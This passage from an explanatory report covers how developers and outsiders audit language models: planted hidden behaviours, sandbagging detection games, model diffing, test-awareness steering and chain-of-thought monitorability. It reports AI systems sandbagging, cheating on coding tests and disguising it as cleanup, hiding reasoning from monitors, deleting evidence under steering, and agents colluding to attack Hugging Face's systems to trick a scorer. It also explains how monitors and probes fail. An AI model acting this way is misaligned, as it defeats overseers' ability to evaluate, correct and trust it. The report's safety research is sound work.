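Three of the black-box tools change how the agent gets text out of the model. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply. User sampling makes the model write the user's message instead of its own. Text completion has the model continue raw text without the chat format. In the "scaffolded" versions of these tools, a helper AI writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them and gives the agent the results. Another tool, Petri, tests models automatically in a set of scenarios and lets the agent read summaries of the most suspicious conversations.

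The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, two kinds of steering vector and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

| Extra tool | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of these three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
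| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The white-box tools helped with some models and got in the way with others.

| Training of the model | Average change with a white-box tool |
|---|---|
| Documents, milder concealment | +6.7 points |
| Conversations, milder concealment | +0.9 points |
| Documents, stronger concealment | −3.5 points |
| Conversations, stronger concealment | −3.8 points |

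These changes average almost exactly zero. Honesty steering lowers the average, and the other four white-box tools average about 39%, slightly better than plain chat.

#### Why prompting came out ahead

Text completion helped only once the researchers automated it. Agents with the plain version didn't use it in two thirds of their audits, whereas the scaffolded version produced a large batch of varied results whenever an agent called it. An agent could also give the scaffolded tools a hint about what to look for. The autoencoder, logit-lens and oracle tools didn't accept hints and always returned readings from the same 50 general prompts. The experiment therefore compared prompting that an agent could tailor to its suspicions with internal readings that it couldn't tailor.

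The 58% average also depends heavily on how the researchers made the models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits of the two kinds of document-trained model, but in an average of only about 31% for the conversation-trained ones. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own flaw will easily write another, but when a flaw arises by accident, the training data is unlikely to include such documents.

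The same training probably explains why white-box tools helped mainly with the easier models. Documents about a topic can leave traces that show up even on unrelated prompts. One document-trained model argued against AI regulation, and the auditing agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 audits using plain chat. It succeeded in 8 with the autoencoder, which showed active features for AI governance and regulation, in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. No white-box tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user sampling helped because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how it treated such users.

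The white-box tools did worse than plain chat on the models with the stronger version of the concealment training. This result is harder for supporters of those tools to explain away, because the training used prompts and prefilled replies and so should have weakened prompting more than tools that read activations. On the hardest models, which combined the stronger concealment training with conversation training, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

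#### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour, regardless of how an agent interpreted it. Some tools that did well on this check did not improve the audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents underused good tools such as text completion. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents spent time investigating those. The agents also didn't always form the right hypothesis from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

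A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same evidence, so these figures depend on the agent as well as the tools. "Black-box" here also includes access that ordinary customers don't get. Someone using a chat window can't remove the chat format or write the start of the model's reply, so an outside auditor would need the company's permission to use the best tools in the table.

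### When the outputs give nothing away

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for detecting sandbagging, which means performing worse on a test than one can. A model that sandbagged on tests of dangerous abilities might be released to the public with too few safeguards. In the game, held at the UK AI Security Institute, the auditors had to decide whether a model was sandbagging at all, whereas AuditBench's agent knew that every model had a hidden behavior.

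One team prepared five models. It trained two to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and left the other three at full ability. It also gave some models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team then had 160 person-hours to find which models were deliberately underperforming by reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes for deception.

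The second team classified one of the five models correctly. According to Taylor and Bloom's commentary on *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, it was more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging. It gave one real sandbagger only a 25% chance and called it "the only model that should be deployed". The probes correctly gave that model high scores on several tests. But the team had good reason not to trust them, because they also reacted to double negatives in a harmless model and failed completely on the other sandbagger.

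Reading the outputs failed to expose the sandbagger because the first team had trained it to match a weaker model's next-token probabilities, so its wrong answers looked like that model's genuine mistakes. In AuditBench, by contrast, the behaviours usually showed up in the text if an agent asked the right question.

In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could retrain the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed in the first phase and cleared one harmless model, but they overlooked the other sandbagger because they ran out of time to retrain it on the relevant test. They got two out of five right, still below the 2.5 that coin-flipping would average.

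Retraining nevertheless produced the most useful result. Training the sandbaggers on a single correct worked example from a test restored their full performance on it. This sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was a poor way to detect sandbagging. If a score jumps from 40% to 60% after one example, the model may have been hiding its ability, or it may have misunderstood the task. A company that only needs to know what its model can do may not care which. But it does need a correct example from the same kind of task, because training a model on tasks where it wasn't sandbagging generally didn't stop it from sandbagging elsewhere. Such examples are hard to write for open-ended research.

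The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* calls white-box methods significantly more promising than black-box ones, but fragile. That seems fair for the probes, which were right about one sandbagger but useless on the other.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A builder can also compare a model with the version it had before the latest training. Researchers call this model diffing. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do it with the scores that a model gives to every possible next token. For each token v, they calculate

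Δ(v) = score in the new version − score in the old version.

They do this across ordinary web text, then list the tokens that most often have the largest increases. Suppose the word "cake" has a probability of 1 in 100,000 after a sentence about the weather, and further training raises its score by 2. That multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, so the probability rises to roughly 7 in 100,000. Nobody would notice this change by reading the model's replies, but the comparison shows it immediately. When Kocher and colleagues tested a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, words about cakes and cooking stood out.

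One pass of this method on models with planted biases found words related to more than a third of the biases, without anyone guessing what to look for. It also beat a method that compares activations, even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as revealing documents.

Other comparisons gave similar results. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two new methods on AuditBench. The white-box method takes the difference between the old and new weights and keeps only its strongest direction. It greatly improved results for document-trained models but barely helped with conversation-trained ones. The black-box method, which exaggerates the differences in output scores, did equally well. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that an AI that describes differences between two models in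 plain language performed about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares models' internal features, presents its method as a way to find "unknown unknowns" that researchers must then confirm by other means.

In these studies, having an earlier version of the model mattered more than seeing the activations. The builder still has an advantage, because it always has the earlier version and all the output scores, while a customer may have neither.

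### Altering a model instead of reading it

White-box access also allows an auditor to change the model, and some of the best recent results come from doing so. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small set of extra weights on models with known behaviours, so that a model with these weights added describes what it has learned. On AuditBench, the method beat every black-box and white-box tool and got at least some correct descriptions from 50 of the 56 models. This changes the original finding that prompting works best.

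However, the descriptions are often wrong. *WaXup* (2026), a related method, raised the share of correct descriptions from conversation-trained models by 5 to 7 percentage points. The relative gains it reports imply that only about 24% were correct even after that improvement. An auditor would have to check each description before relying on it.

Some methods that read a model's internals also beat prompting. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained more than 720 models to follow known decision rules. Gradient-based methods, which calculate how much a small change in each part of the input would change the output, identified the rules better than black-box methods did, but other white-box methods did poorly.

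### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The best example of access to a model's internals changing an audit's conclusion is the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Google DeepMind's team cites when arguing for partial readings. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* gives the details.

The main test had 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to act badly, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The model acted badly in none of them, and more than 80% of the time it wrote that it suspected a test. Researchers then chose 14 directions in its activations that might represent this suspicion. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, such as one for "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting texts, such as a sentence calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real.

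Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions in up to 8–9% of scenarios, though most gave rates of 1–5% or zero. As a control, the researchers disturbed the model with the same strength along ten random features and saw no misaligned actions, so interference alone doesn't explain the effect.

In one scenario, the model had been secretly sharing its company's techniques with students, and a scan was about to expose it. A maintenance window gave it a chance to delete the files without leaving a record. It normally refused to do so, but with one of the directions suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted them. A sense of being tested might have contributed to the original refusal, but nobody could have told that from the model's answer, which didn't mention a test.

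Anthropic interpreted these results cautiously. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to only a few percent, and on a test about financial crime it stayed at zero. Even the 8–9% rate was below the roughly 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4 with nothing suppressed. The result also doesn't mean that the model was strategically deceiving its testers, since recognising a test might remind it of its principles. The altered model deleted the files without the reasoning that usually precedes doing so, which suggests that suppression may have damaged its judgement. In unaltered responses, the features only weakly predicted whether the model behaved well. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, and recommended that white-box audits become a standard part of testing before release.

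The 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, so it is a poor estimate of how the model would behave in real use. The testers already had reason to worry from the model's own text, but they couldn't learn from it how the model would act without the suspicion. More realistic tests, which Anthropic also calls for, might have shown this as well. The issue has continued with later models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

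### What planted flaws can show

Researchers plant flaws because they can't score an audit without knowing the right answer. But a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network, whereas a natural flaw might be more spread out. Taylor and Bloom give a reason why a planted flaw may be harder to find. Their sandbaggers learned to imitate a weaker model and probably had no concept of themselves as sandbagging, so a probe had less to find. A model that decided to sandbag would have to work out when and how, perhaps in its written reasoning, but it might also resist attempts to bring out its full ability.

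Some models hardly show the flaw planted in them, so an auditor who misses it may not have done anything wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from a smaller version of AuditBench. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the untrained model did.

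Some AuditBench models also had a flaw that nobody had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for unintended behaviour and found that these models continued past the end of their answers and invented the user's next message. The cause was an error in the data for the stronger concealment training, where about 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. They had found the flaw by reading outputs and explained it with the training data, but it was an obvious flaw, and nothing had taught the models to hide it.

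A better experiment would use flaws that nobody trained in directly. A commenter on Taylor and Bloom's post suggested giving a model a reason to sandbag without training it to do so. Taylor and Bloom propose a game in which a model can cause harm reliably only if it has some idea of its own goals. Auditors with equal time and skill would get different access, assigned at random: chat alone, chat with the earlier version, the training data, weights they could only read, or weights they could also change. Some models should have no flaw, so that false alarms count against a method.

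Testing whether access to the weights helps would take many more models than anyone has used in a game with human auditors. If chat alone found half of the flaws and access to the weights found 70%, researchers would need about 90 audits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Institute's game had one team of auditors and, including a practice round, ten models.

The most convincing evidence would come from real products. Before releasing a model, a company could have one team audit it by testing and another with full access to its internals, then seal both reports for a year. If the second report listed serious flaws that the first had missed and that users later ran into, without many false alarms, the case for looking inside would be very strong. If the two reports did equally well over many releases, companies would have little reason to pay for both. The experiment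 couldn't count flaws that stayed hidden all year, though, and those are the flaws for which access to the internals is most needed.

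## Whether a model's written reasoning still shows its thinking

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so an auditor can study this text, called the chain of thought, as well as the model's answers and activations. It often describes what the model is about to do and why. An auditor can read it without the model's weights or any probes. A second language model can also read it, so a company can monitor far more activity than its staff could.

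*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called models' written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Its authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, and included both Neel Nanda and Dan Hendrycks, who disagree about mechanistic interpretability. A monitor can look for an intention to misbehave in reasoning written in ordinary language, but models may not keep reasoning this way. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that developers could lose the opportunity by changing what they reward in training or by building models that reason in activations instead of words.

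### When a model has to write things down

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers and then chooses the next token. Later tokens can look back at earlier activations, but a result first computed at layer 80 is available only to the layers above it. To use that result in lower layers, the model has to write it as a token, which enters at the bottom of the stack. Suppose a problem needs 200 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and a model has 90 layers that can each do one step. To solve the problem, the model has to write down an intermediate result by step 90 and another by step 180.

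On hard enough problems, a model's written reasoning is part of the computation that produces its answer. On easier ones, the model can reach its answer within its layers, and the reasoning it writes may have little to do with how it got there. Even on hard problems, the text only has to carry the information the model needs, and it could in principle do so in a code that no human reader would notice.

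### Measuring what the text reveals

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is hard to check, so researchers often measure monitorability instead, which is whether a monitor can tell from the text what the model did. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), monitoring fails if the text leaves out the relevant information, if it contains the information in a form that is hard to follow, or if the monitor misjudges a clear statement. The first failure is the most serious, because even a better monitor can't recover information that isn't there.

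OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of whether a model's written reasoning shows its thinking. In one, researchers change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question, and ask a monitor whether the change influenced the answer. Suppose a model answers B in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 70 of 100 with a hint that points to B. The hint clearly matters, but about 20 of those 70 answers would probably have been B anyway, and nobody can tell which. Weak hints make this problem worse, so OpenAI doesn't report a result if fewer than 10% of the cases show a detectable effect. In other tests, researchers ask the monitor which steps a model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether the model cheated on a coding task.

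The score, g-mean², is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches every real case but scores 0 because it clears no innocent ones.

OpenAI runs each test with one monitor that gets only the chain of thought, one that gets only the model's actions and final answers, and one that gets everything. Monitors given the reasoning do much better than those given only actions and answers, and they generally improve as the model writes more.

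### GPT-6 Astra writes less and controls it better

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline in monitorability came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, that left out the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared chains of the same length, the gap between the two models mostly closed for longer chains.

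The gap remained in some tests. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a way of cheating as routine code cleanup, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rules.

Astra's actions, by contrast, were easier to monitor than Sol's, but sometimes because Astra was worse at hiding what it did. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and monitors caught Astra more often for this reason.

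OpenAI and the AI Security Institute also measured abilities that could help a model get past a monitor.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, chains of 750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability in the Institute's test | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
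| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor of its reasoning caught, when OpenAI told the model to hide them | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The first two rows concern a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI told Astra to answer a question about a historical official while thinking about something else. Astra filled its chain of thought with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. The older models wrote about the question anyway. A model that can do this on request might also be able to do it without being asked.

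The third row measures problems by how long they take a person. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the tasks models could complete without written reasoning had doubled in length roughly every year. At that rate, a rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes would take about three years. The two studies used different tasks, and the Institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. But even half the measured increase would be large for one generation of models.

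For the last row, OpenAI told the models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. On 400 questions, that is about 64 fewer right answers. If Astra was also hiding what it did, the monitor would flag at most about seven of those lost answers. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which is also given the answers, caught almost none. The reasoning was the best evidence available, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model is ignorant or pretending.

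These tests measure ability, since OpenAI asked for the bad behaviour. In one experiment, though, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, without asking it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and none at all in some successful attacks. The monitor that read its reasoning caught every attack when Astra hadn't been told about it, and substantially fewer when it had. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught them all.

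The system card for OpenAI's Astra reports that the model became harder to monitor even in tests that did not ask it to evade monitoring. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, understates the problem by attributing it to tests that explicitly asked the model to do so.

### Hard reasoning still shows

Astra did fail one important test. OpenAI gave it a programming job along with a secret maths problem that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to hide the solution in its code. Astra could solve such problems during the job, but a monitor with access to everything always noticed. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't conceal complex reasoning inside text about something else, so the risk is largely limited to misbehaviour simple enough to need no written working.

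That fits the argument about layers, but models can solve more problems without written reasoning as they improve. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its chain of thought rose during reinforcement learning, as did its ability to solve problems without one. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not cause this by directly rewarding or penalising what the model wrote in its reasoning.

The cause is disputed. Astra uses recurrent depth, which usually means running activations through the same layers more than once. A 90-layer model that ran through all its layers three times could do 270 steps before choosing a token, enough for the 200-step problem above without writing anything down. OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, doubts that recurrent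 depth had so little to do with the loss of monitorability. A convincing answer would require comparing two models trained identically except for the repeated layers.

Anthropic has seen a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.2, which Lindsey describes as much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems silently.

An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed a different kind of mismatch, between its written reasoning and its outputs. Anthropic gave it work to continue in which it had already begun to compromise a research project. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that it kept compromising the project in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When it did, its outputs failed to match its reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6, according to the newsletter post *Anthropic used the forbidden technique to train Mythos*. The mismatch is alarming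 as a sign of covert behaviour, but it is also evidence for reading the chain of thought, because someone who saw only the outputs would have had nothing to compare them with.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into practice software. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them then attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

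Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their main evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. This was far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also altered some of the transcripts.

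Even so, the investigators learned a lot from the written reasoning that they could not have learned from a log of commands. It showed how agents reacted to finding one another, and that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. In a passage of its report quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible for agents that wrote as openly as these did, though the company was judging its own system after the fact.

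The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, an internal research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators therefore had only what the agents had written and done. With access to the model, they could have repeated a run with one fact changed, for instance by telling an agent that the scorer checked only its final answer, to see whether it still joined in. A transcript can show that an agent wrote about the scorer before it attacked, but not whether it would have attacked anyway.

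Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in either report, and argues that the model's internals could have been read but were not. He grants that tools for reading the internals of agents over such long runs are still immature. Access to the weights might therefore have helped the investigators more by letting them rerun the model than by letting them examine its internals.

### What outsiders lose

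While models had to write out their reasoning, an auditor without the weights could still learn why a model did something, so black-box access was almost as useful as white-box access for some questions. As models write out less of their reasoning, outsiders lose more than builders do, because builders can still examine the activations, while outsiders can only observe what the model does.

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can become much less useful if the model needs to work out fewer of its harmful plans in text, even if the monitor's detection rate for each kind of plan stays the same. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of harmful plans that the model has to work out in text and 10% of those it doesn't. It catches 50% of all harmful plans if half of them need written working, but only 26% if a fifth do.

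Outsiders also rarely see a model's raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, let the Hugging Face investigators publish only thirty direct excerpts from agents' reasoning. During the AI Security Institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of some long runs lacked the reasoning summaries that OpenAI supplies to users. The Institute also found that Astra's raw reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models and contained more unclear phrases.

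White-box monitoring can make up for some of this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2's behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, readings of the model's internals linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about which way the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

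Readings of activations also have weaknesses. Henry points to an experiment in which researchers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. Researchers have also used written reasoning to check such readings, by seeing whether a probe for suspicion reacted when a model wrote that it was suspicious. They will have fewer of these checks if models write out less of their reasoning.

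### How to tell whether the view is closing

*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". OpenAI says it will not accept a decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it hasn't published the limit.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that explicit training made models easier to monitor, including models whose monitorability had already fallen, and made their reasoning more faithful. Developers may therefore be able to reverse the decline, but no one yet knows whether the gains would last through further training or hold up if a model adapted to evade the monitor.

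Developers should report monitorability at the same effort setting as well as at the same length. Comparing chains of thought of equal length shows how informative the text is when a model writes it, but comparing models at the same setting is closer to what a monitor would face in practice. At OpenAI's medium setting, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

The length of problem that models can solve without writing anything down gives an earlier warning, especially if researchers measure it on sabotage and deception as well as maths. The secret maths problem is the test to watch most closely. If a model solved problems that it can't do without written working, and a monitor with access to everything detected no sign of that working, researchers would lose their main reason for trusting the text. They will have to keep finding harder problems for this test,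 since a problem that a model can solve without writing no longer tests whether it can hide its reasoning.

Anthropic could publish how often its readings of a model's activations show awareness of a test and how often the model mentions the test in writing, using the same set of transcripts for both. If the difference grew while the tools for reading activations stayed the same, the text would be revealing less.

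These measurements are reliable only if models don't manipulate them. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable, its reasoning revealed less about its cheating, but it seemed unable to become more monitorable when asked. For now, that makes a high monitorability score hard to fake. If a later model could raise its score on request, a good result might only mean that the model had recognised the test.

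## What companies and governments can learn about a rival's model

Outsiders seldom see a model's raw reasoning, but some can learn much more than others, depending on their access. A competitor or foreign government may have only a customer account, may have downloaded the weights, or may rely on an evaluator allowed to see the builder's files.

### Testing a rival as a customer

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, the interface that lets paying developers send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models so they wouldn't interfere with the tests. An API returns text, so OpenAI couldn't examine Claude's weights or activations.

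| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password in their instructions secret | Perfect scores, like OpenAI's o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding false statements | Refused up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more things up |
| Scheming | Sonnet 4 did best along with o3, while Opus 4 did worse with written reasoning than without |

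Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models and judged o3 the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more often cooperated with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models better at resisting jailbreaks than general chat models such as GPT-4.1.

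In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tried to trick Opus 4 into repeating its instructions, which contained a password. The model wrote that this was a classic attack and that it should return nothing, then revealed the password anyway. OpenAI could report the failure, but such tests didn't let it look for the activations that made the password more likely.

The tests could also miss weaknesses peculiar to Claude. In one set, OpenAI reused unchanged prompts that people had developed by attacking its own models. Attacking Claude directly might have revealed more weaknesses. OpenAI warns against precise comparisons, partly because each company knows its own models much better than its rival's.

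Test awareness also makes a rival's model harder to evaluate. UK AISI, the government institute that also tested GPT-6 Astra, found that models can reliably tell alignment tests from ordinary use when researchers ask them to. Anthropic could suppress Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested and see what changed, whereas a rival with an API can only write more realistic tests. The rival's access also depends on the builder's goodwill, and Techzine reports that Anthropic later revoked OpenAI's access in a separate dispute.

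### What the answers reveal about the network

A customer can sometimes recover a few facts about the network itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in queries. This matrix scores the possible next tokens. They also learned that the residual stream holds 1,024 numbers in one model and 2,048 in the other. They found the size of the residual stream in the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo too, and estimated that recovering that model's full last matrix would cost less than $2,000.

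OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. The researchers had breached the companies' secrecy but learned little about how the models worked. They recovered the matrix only up to a change of coordinates, and it covers only the last step, so all the computation before that step stayed hidden.

### Copying a skill without understanding it

A rival can learn to reproduce a model's behaviour through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the rival sends the teacher a prompt x, collects its answer as a series of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce

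−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … ,

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. If the student gives a token a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the total. At 50%, it adds only 0.7. The formula contains the teacher's words and nothing about how the teacher arrived at them.

Companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and tool use. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000, but in some of them Claude graded answers, serving as a reward model for DeepSeek's own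 training.

The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that in June, Anthropic told US senators and White House officials that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen team had used nearly 25,000 accounts to distill Claude. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and accused seven Chinese labs in all, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. That month, three US agencies also accused six Chinese companies in an advisory, which Defense One covered in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

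TechRadar notes that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations of this kind. The attributions rest largely on account data that outsiders can't check. Even if they are all correct, they don't measure how much China's AI sector owes to distillation, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out.

A successful copy would still leave the copier with very little understanding of Claude. According to UC Today's *Anthropic Seeks US Action Over Alibaba’s Alleged AI Distillation Campaign*, the operators collected Claude's answers and did not target its weights, source code or training data. They could use those answers to train a second network, but nobody could interpret that one either. They could inspect its activations freely, but it might solve the same problems by a different method from Claude's.

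DeepSeek came closest to asking how Claude thinks. It prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The resulting text is good training material but weak evidence about the computation that produced the answer, because Claude was composing a plausible account afterward.

A copy is also a poor guide to the original's behaviour in situations the copier didn't collect examples of. A copy trained only on Claude's coding conversations may write code much as Claude does but respond quite differently to a request for help with a weapon. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. So a rival couldn't safely assume that Claude would behave as its copy does in tests.

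According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Copying the model did not require understanding it, which nobody could have done in a day.

### Studying weights that a rival has published

Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access and can do most of what its builder can. Researchers at Goodfire in the United States audited the neurons of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and extended the work to Moonshot's Kimi K3 without help from either company. They mainly wanted to learn about neural networks in general.

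The US government has mostly studied how rival models behave. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption, and looked at their censorship. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, covered help with cyberattacks, answers to sensitive biological questions and resistance to jailbreaks.

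CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3. TechInformed reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, the model reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. The later steps are harder, so the step counts aren't proportional to capability. CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap on the hardest tasks. A student model that learned mainly from examples of easier work could show such a gap, but so could a model with less computing power or less training on cyber tasks. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

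Having the weights improves even behavioural tests. A government can run the model on its own computers, so the company can't see the questions or change the model partway through. It can also test how the model behaves with its safeguards removed. CAISI (2026) says of GLM-5.2 that users who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks. Testing whether the published model refuses requests therefore doesn't show how the version an attacker would run behaves.

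The remaining disadvantages are practical. At half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, so storing the weights alone would require at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Outsiders also lack the checkpoints and the training data, which helped auditors so much in Anthropic's game. And the published file may not be the model the company itself uses.

Even a well-equipped government couldn't rule out a backdoor in a rival's model. Suppose the model writes insecure code only when a prompt contains three particular tokens in a row, from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10^15 possible triggers, so a billion random tests of one trigger each would cover about a millionth of them. An investigator might use gradients to guide the search, or guess that the trigger was the name of a ministry, but finding nothing would be only weak evidence that the model had no backdoor. The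 builder has an advantage over the investigator only if it planted the trigger or can find it in the training data.

### Opening the files to an evaluator

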